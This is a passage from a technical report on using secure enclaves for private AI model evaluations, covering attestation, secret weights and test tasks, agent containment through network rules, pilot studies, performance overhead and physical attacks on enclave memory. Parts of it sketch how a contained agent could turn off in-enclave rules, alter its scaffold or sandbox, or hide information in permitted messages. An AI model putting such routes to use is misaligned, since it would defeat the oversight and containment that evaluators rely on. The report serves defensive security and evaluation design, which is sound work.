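The accelerator is a separate chip, so the protection must also cover the connection to it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe how this works on NVIDIA's B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The accelerator has its own attestation report and releases the keys for an encrypted connection only after the attestation check succeeds. When a model runs on several accelerators, the accelerators also encrypt the data they exchange.

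A verifier can interpret a measurement only if it knows which software produces it. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to come from public source code that builds into exactly the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild it and compare the result, and a single published mismatch would expose a substitution. The lowest layers are an exception because chipmakers keep their firmware secret. Users have to trust the chipmaker anyway, since it vouches for the signatures, and have to assume that it will not conspire with the cloud provider.

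### Hiding the weights or the tasks

An enclave lets a developer place a model's weights on an evaluator's machine without exposing them. This would make it easier to run a closed model in the evaluator's own sealed network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that strongly recommends enclaves for models whose weights would attract the most capable attackers.

The attestation check requires messages in both directions, so the operator has to complete it before sealing the network. After that, the key server can be offline while agents run, because the weights load only once. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest connecting the key server only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights.

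An evaluator can also use an enclave to keep its tasks secret from the developer that hosts the model. If only the enclave can decrypt the session, the developer cannot read the conversation, even though it supplies the hardware and the weights. Evaluators want this secrecy because a model trained on their test questions gets an inflated score. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it covered.

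The tasks remain secret only if nobody decrypts the requests before they reach the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a weaker arrangement in which the service provider decrypts each request and then forwards it to the enclave. This protects the weights but not the tasks. A broker on the evaluator's side can still check and rewrite requests, as long as it does so before encrypting them.

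### Containing the agent still takes a network rule

An enclave keeps the machine's owner out, but the code inside can still send data to any address it can reach. Trask and colleagues warn that an enclave running untrusted code could copy all of a user's data out. An agent with open internet access could attack other people's computers as easily from an enclave as from an ordinary server.

Even with an enclave, containing an agent requires a rule about where it may connect. If the rule is part of the measured software, for instance as firewall settings in the enclave's operating system, attestation can prove to a remote party that the enclave started with it. Attestation does not cover a rule kept elsewhere. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave communicates only through a tunnel to programs on the host machine, which contact the key server, the storage and the users.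 With Amazon's enclaves, a settings file lists the services that the enclave may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this list may be too permissive or out of date. If a program on the host enforces the list, the enclave could pass its attestation check even though the list allows far too much.

An agent that takes control of the enclave's operating system can turn off a rule inside the enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its scaffold, weights or sandbox, the enclave's fingerprint would no longer match and the run would halt immediately. But they describe taking each layer's fingerprint as it loads, so a change to a program already in memory would not alter the fingerprint. Catching such a change would require measurements during the run. An evaluation should therefore have both a measured rule inside the enclave, which the other party can verify,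 and a firewall outside it, which an agent in control of the enclave cannot change.

The sandbox should be separate from the enclave that holds the weights, as in any co-located test. If the tasks must stay secret from the developer, the sandbox can stay with the evaluator or run in a second enclave whose measured rule allows connections only to the first.

Secrecy also makes monitoring harder. A developer that can't read the conversation can't watch for an agent that goes beyond its scope, but Anthropic expects live monitoring in tests of its riskiest models. The monitor could run inside the enclave, as part of the software that both sides approve, and send out only alarms. The host can still stop the agent by switching off the enclave, which is the host's only special privilege in the system that Trask and colleagues describe.

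### Three tests of private evaluation

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report an early pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on other people's private data, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In 2024, they ran the small open model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset, in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to move the data, compute and return the results. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that, because the model and data were both public, the pilot did not show that UK AISI or Anthropic would trust an enclave with real secrets.

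*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclave that runs a benchmark on a model and publishes a signed record linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the data. Users can then check that the model answering their questions is the one that got the score. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave without an accelerator, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks.

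The enclave processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary accelerator. At that speed, the 50 million output tokens in the worked case would alone take about ten months. The same number of processor cores without an enclave processed only 2.04 tokens per second, so most of the slowdown came from the lack of an accelerator. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of accelerator inference, but in their price table that ratio is for processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48 ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens).

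Compressing the model to fit in the enclave may also have changed the result. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, while the uncompressed model on the accelerator scored 58.9%. An evaluator who has to compress a model to test it privately may therefore get different results than the original model would give.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in an enclave with one H100 on Google's cloud. The independent evaluator AVERI tested it with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. The evaluators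 couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

The design also lets each side hide parts of its code. Hidden code may call only functions from an approved list, such as arithmetic on the model's internal numbers, and none of these can send data out. The list therefore works as a network restriction that the other side can verify without reading the code. The pilot did not fully achieve this because Google's software contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything.

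Trask and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps. Outsiders cannot exactly rebuild the operating system that Google supplies for its enclaves, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. An evaluator who seriously distrusted a developer would want another company to host the test and verify the attestation. Even so, the pilot protected the evaluators much better than a promise not to keep their prompts would have.

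All three tests sent prompts to a model and scored the answers. They support using enclaves for secrecy, but none involved an agent with tools, so they provide no evidence about containment. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### How much slower the model runs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a suitable accelerator could reduce their enclave's overhead to as little as five times. The overhead is far smaller on newer hardware. Asad and Grunseid, of the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same B200 server with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1 to 3% of their throughput, while standard software lost 30 to 40%.

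The calculations themselves are hardly any slower. The delay comes from the encrypted connections, and each instruction that the processor sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. Standard vLLM sends about 185 instructions for every step, in which it generates one token for each conversation in progress:

added time per step = 185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

In this test, a step took about 4.5 ms without the protection and about 50% longer with it. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. In a simulation of a typical step, it cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The traffic between accelerators is harder to speed up. It is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so the slowdown depends on the lengths of the prompt and reply and on how the operator divides the model among accelerators.

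| Test on B200 accelerators | Prompt and reply (tokens) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator, standard software | Not given | 34 to 39% |
| Four accelerators, tuned | 1,024 and 2,048 | 1.5% |
| Eight accelerators, tuned | 1,024 and 2,048 | About 3% |
| Eight accelerators, tuned | 1,024 and 256 | 14.4% |
| Four accelerators, with heavy traffic between them | 32,000 and 256 | 14.5% |
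| Eight accelerators, with little traffic between them | 32,000 and 256 | 1.9% |

Other studies have found broadly similar results. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an enclave added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that also identified transfers between processor and accelerator as an important source of delay.

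In the worked case, an average request has 40,000 tokens and a reply has 500, so the last two rows of the table are the closest match. A loss of 2 to 15% is a reasonable planning range. Prompt caching would probably push it towards the lower end, because the model then has much less of each prompt to read. If s is the share of throughput lost, then

new cost = old cost ÷ (1 − s)

The table below applies this formula to the cheapest co-located arrangement, with 50 runs at once, and to the remote link with caching.

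| Throughput lost | Time for 500 runs | Two local servers | Remote replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 hours | $267 | $5,050 |
| 3% | 5.7 hours | $275 | $5,206 |
| 14.5% | 6.5 hours | $312 | $5,906 |
| 39% | 9.1 hours | $437 | $8,279 |

These figures are on the high side because they assume that each whole turn slows down, including the time the agent spends running commands, and that a remote provider passes on the full cost. But they leave out the connection between the two servers. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the fast direct path between accelerators in different servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the slower alternative. An evaluator could avoid the problem by using eight B200s, whose 1,464 GB of usable memory would hold the trillion-parameter model and about 46 average runs.

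In one test, encryption slowed the loading of weights from 51.6 GB per second to 3.5. Even at that speed, a terabyte of weights would load in less than five minutes, and an evaluation needs to load them only once.

Computing overhead is therefore unlikely to determine whether an evaluator uses an enclave, and people's time matters more. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is now agreeing on contracts and reviewing code. The 2024 pilot fits this view, since its participants spent about 96% of the time on everything except the computation and data transfer.

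### Physical attacks on enclave memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks in which someone with physical access to a server places a cheap device between the processor and its memory. All three undermine the claim that an enclave protects its contents from the machine's owner.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access | Under €50 | Exposes protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
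| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Reveals the key that an Intel enclave uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Reveals secret keys on newer Intel and AMD servers and allows forged attestations |

KU Leuven in Belgium announced Battering RAM, an attack its researchers developed with colleagues in the UK. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* covers the second attack, WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. That team then extended its work in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), which reports that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With this key, they could sign false attestations on any processor. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running AI software with no protection. Earlier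 work had put the cost of the necessary equipment at about $170,000.

The attacker needs little time at the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix this weakness. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's position that its enclaves are not meant to withstand such physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel also said an update could not change the memory encryption on its current processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use.

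The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data center and mainly fears hackers. It is less reassuring in an evaluation, because the party with physical access may be the one the enclave is supposed to keep out. The evaluator's staff could try to extract the weights from an enclave on their premises, and the developer's staff could try to read the tasks if the enclave is in the developer's data center. The 2026 pilot ran in Google's data center, so AVERI and Singapore's institute still had to trust Google not to tamper with the servers.

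Chuang and colleagues recommend that users either check whether the hardware is in a secure location or accept attestations only from specific processors known to be in one. Both are practical for an evaluation, which uses a few machines that the two sides can agree on in advance. Accepting only listed processors would also block attestations forged with a key stolen from a machine not on the list. The two sides could place the hardware with a third party they both trust.

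Attacks that require attaching a device to a server threaten secrecy between organizations more than containment, because an agent cannot attach one. Side channels reveal secrets through effects such as timing or the use of shared processor parts, and exploiting them may not require physical access. NVIDIA's protected mode disables precise timers and profiling tools to reduce such leaks. The report on the 2024 pilot warns that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between accelerators might reveal information about the model. Running the sandbox on a separate physical machine also keeps an agent away from side channels inside the server.

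Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that users can choose which manufacturer's attestation to trust. This makes a false score less likely but a leak of the weights and tasks more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave would expose them.

### Remaining routes by class

| Class | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted messages | An agent hides information in text that may leave the enclave | Limits on size and on who receives the text |
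| Flaws in the enclave's software | A request exploits the serving engine, which has access to the decrypted weights | Patches, a broker and an outside firewall |
| Configuration | An operator allows too many connections or leaves debugging on | Measured network rules, and a verifier that rejects debugging mode |
| Key release | An attacker changes the policy that determines who gets the decryption key | A key server that is offline except when the weights load |
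| Build process | Malicious code gets into the software before anyone measures it | Public source code and repeatable builds |
| Side channels | Timing or shared hardware reveals a secret | Separate machines |
| Physical access | Someone at the server reads its memory or forges an attestation | A trusted host and a list of accepted processors |

Attestation does not remove software flaws, because it identifies the code a server runs without showing that the code is safe. A server running a version of vLLM with a known flaw could still produce a valid attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that errors in how an enclave reads its input could let an attacker run code inside it. Attestation does help with patching, because an evaluator can check the server's software version and refuse to connect if it is too old. On an ordinary remote link, the evaluator has to trust the developer's claim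 that its servers are up to date.

The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient choice for key release. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the release policy and decrypt the weights outside any enclave. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer then has to build it securely and make sure it verifies attestations correctly.

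Developers should also remove an enclave version from the key server's policy as soon as they retire it. If they replace a version because of a security flaw but forget to withdraw its permission, an attacker could start the old version, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.
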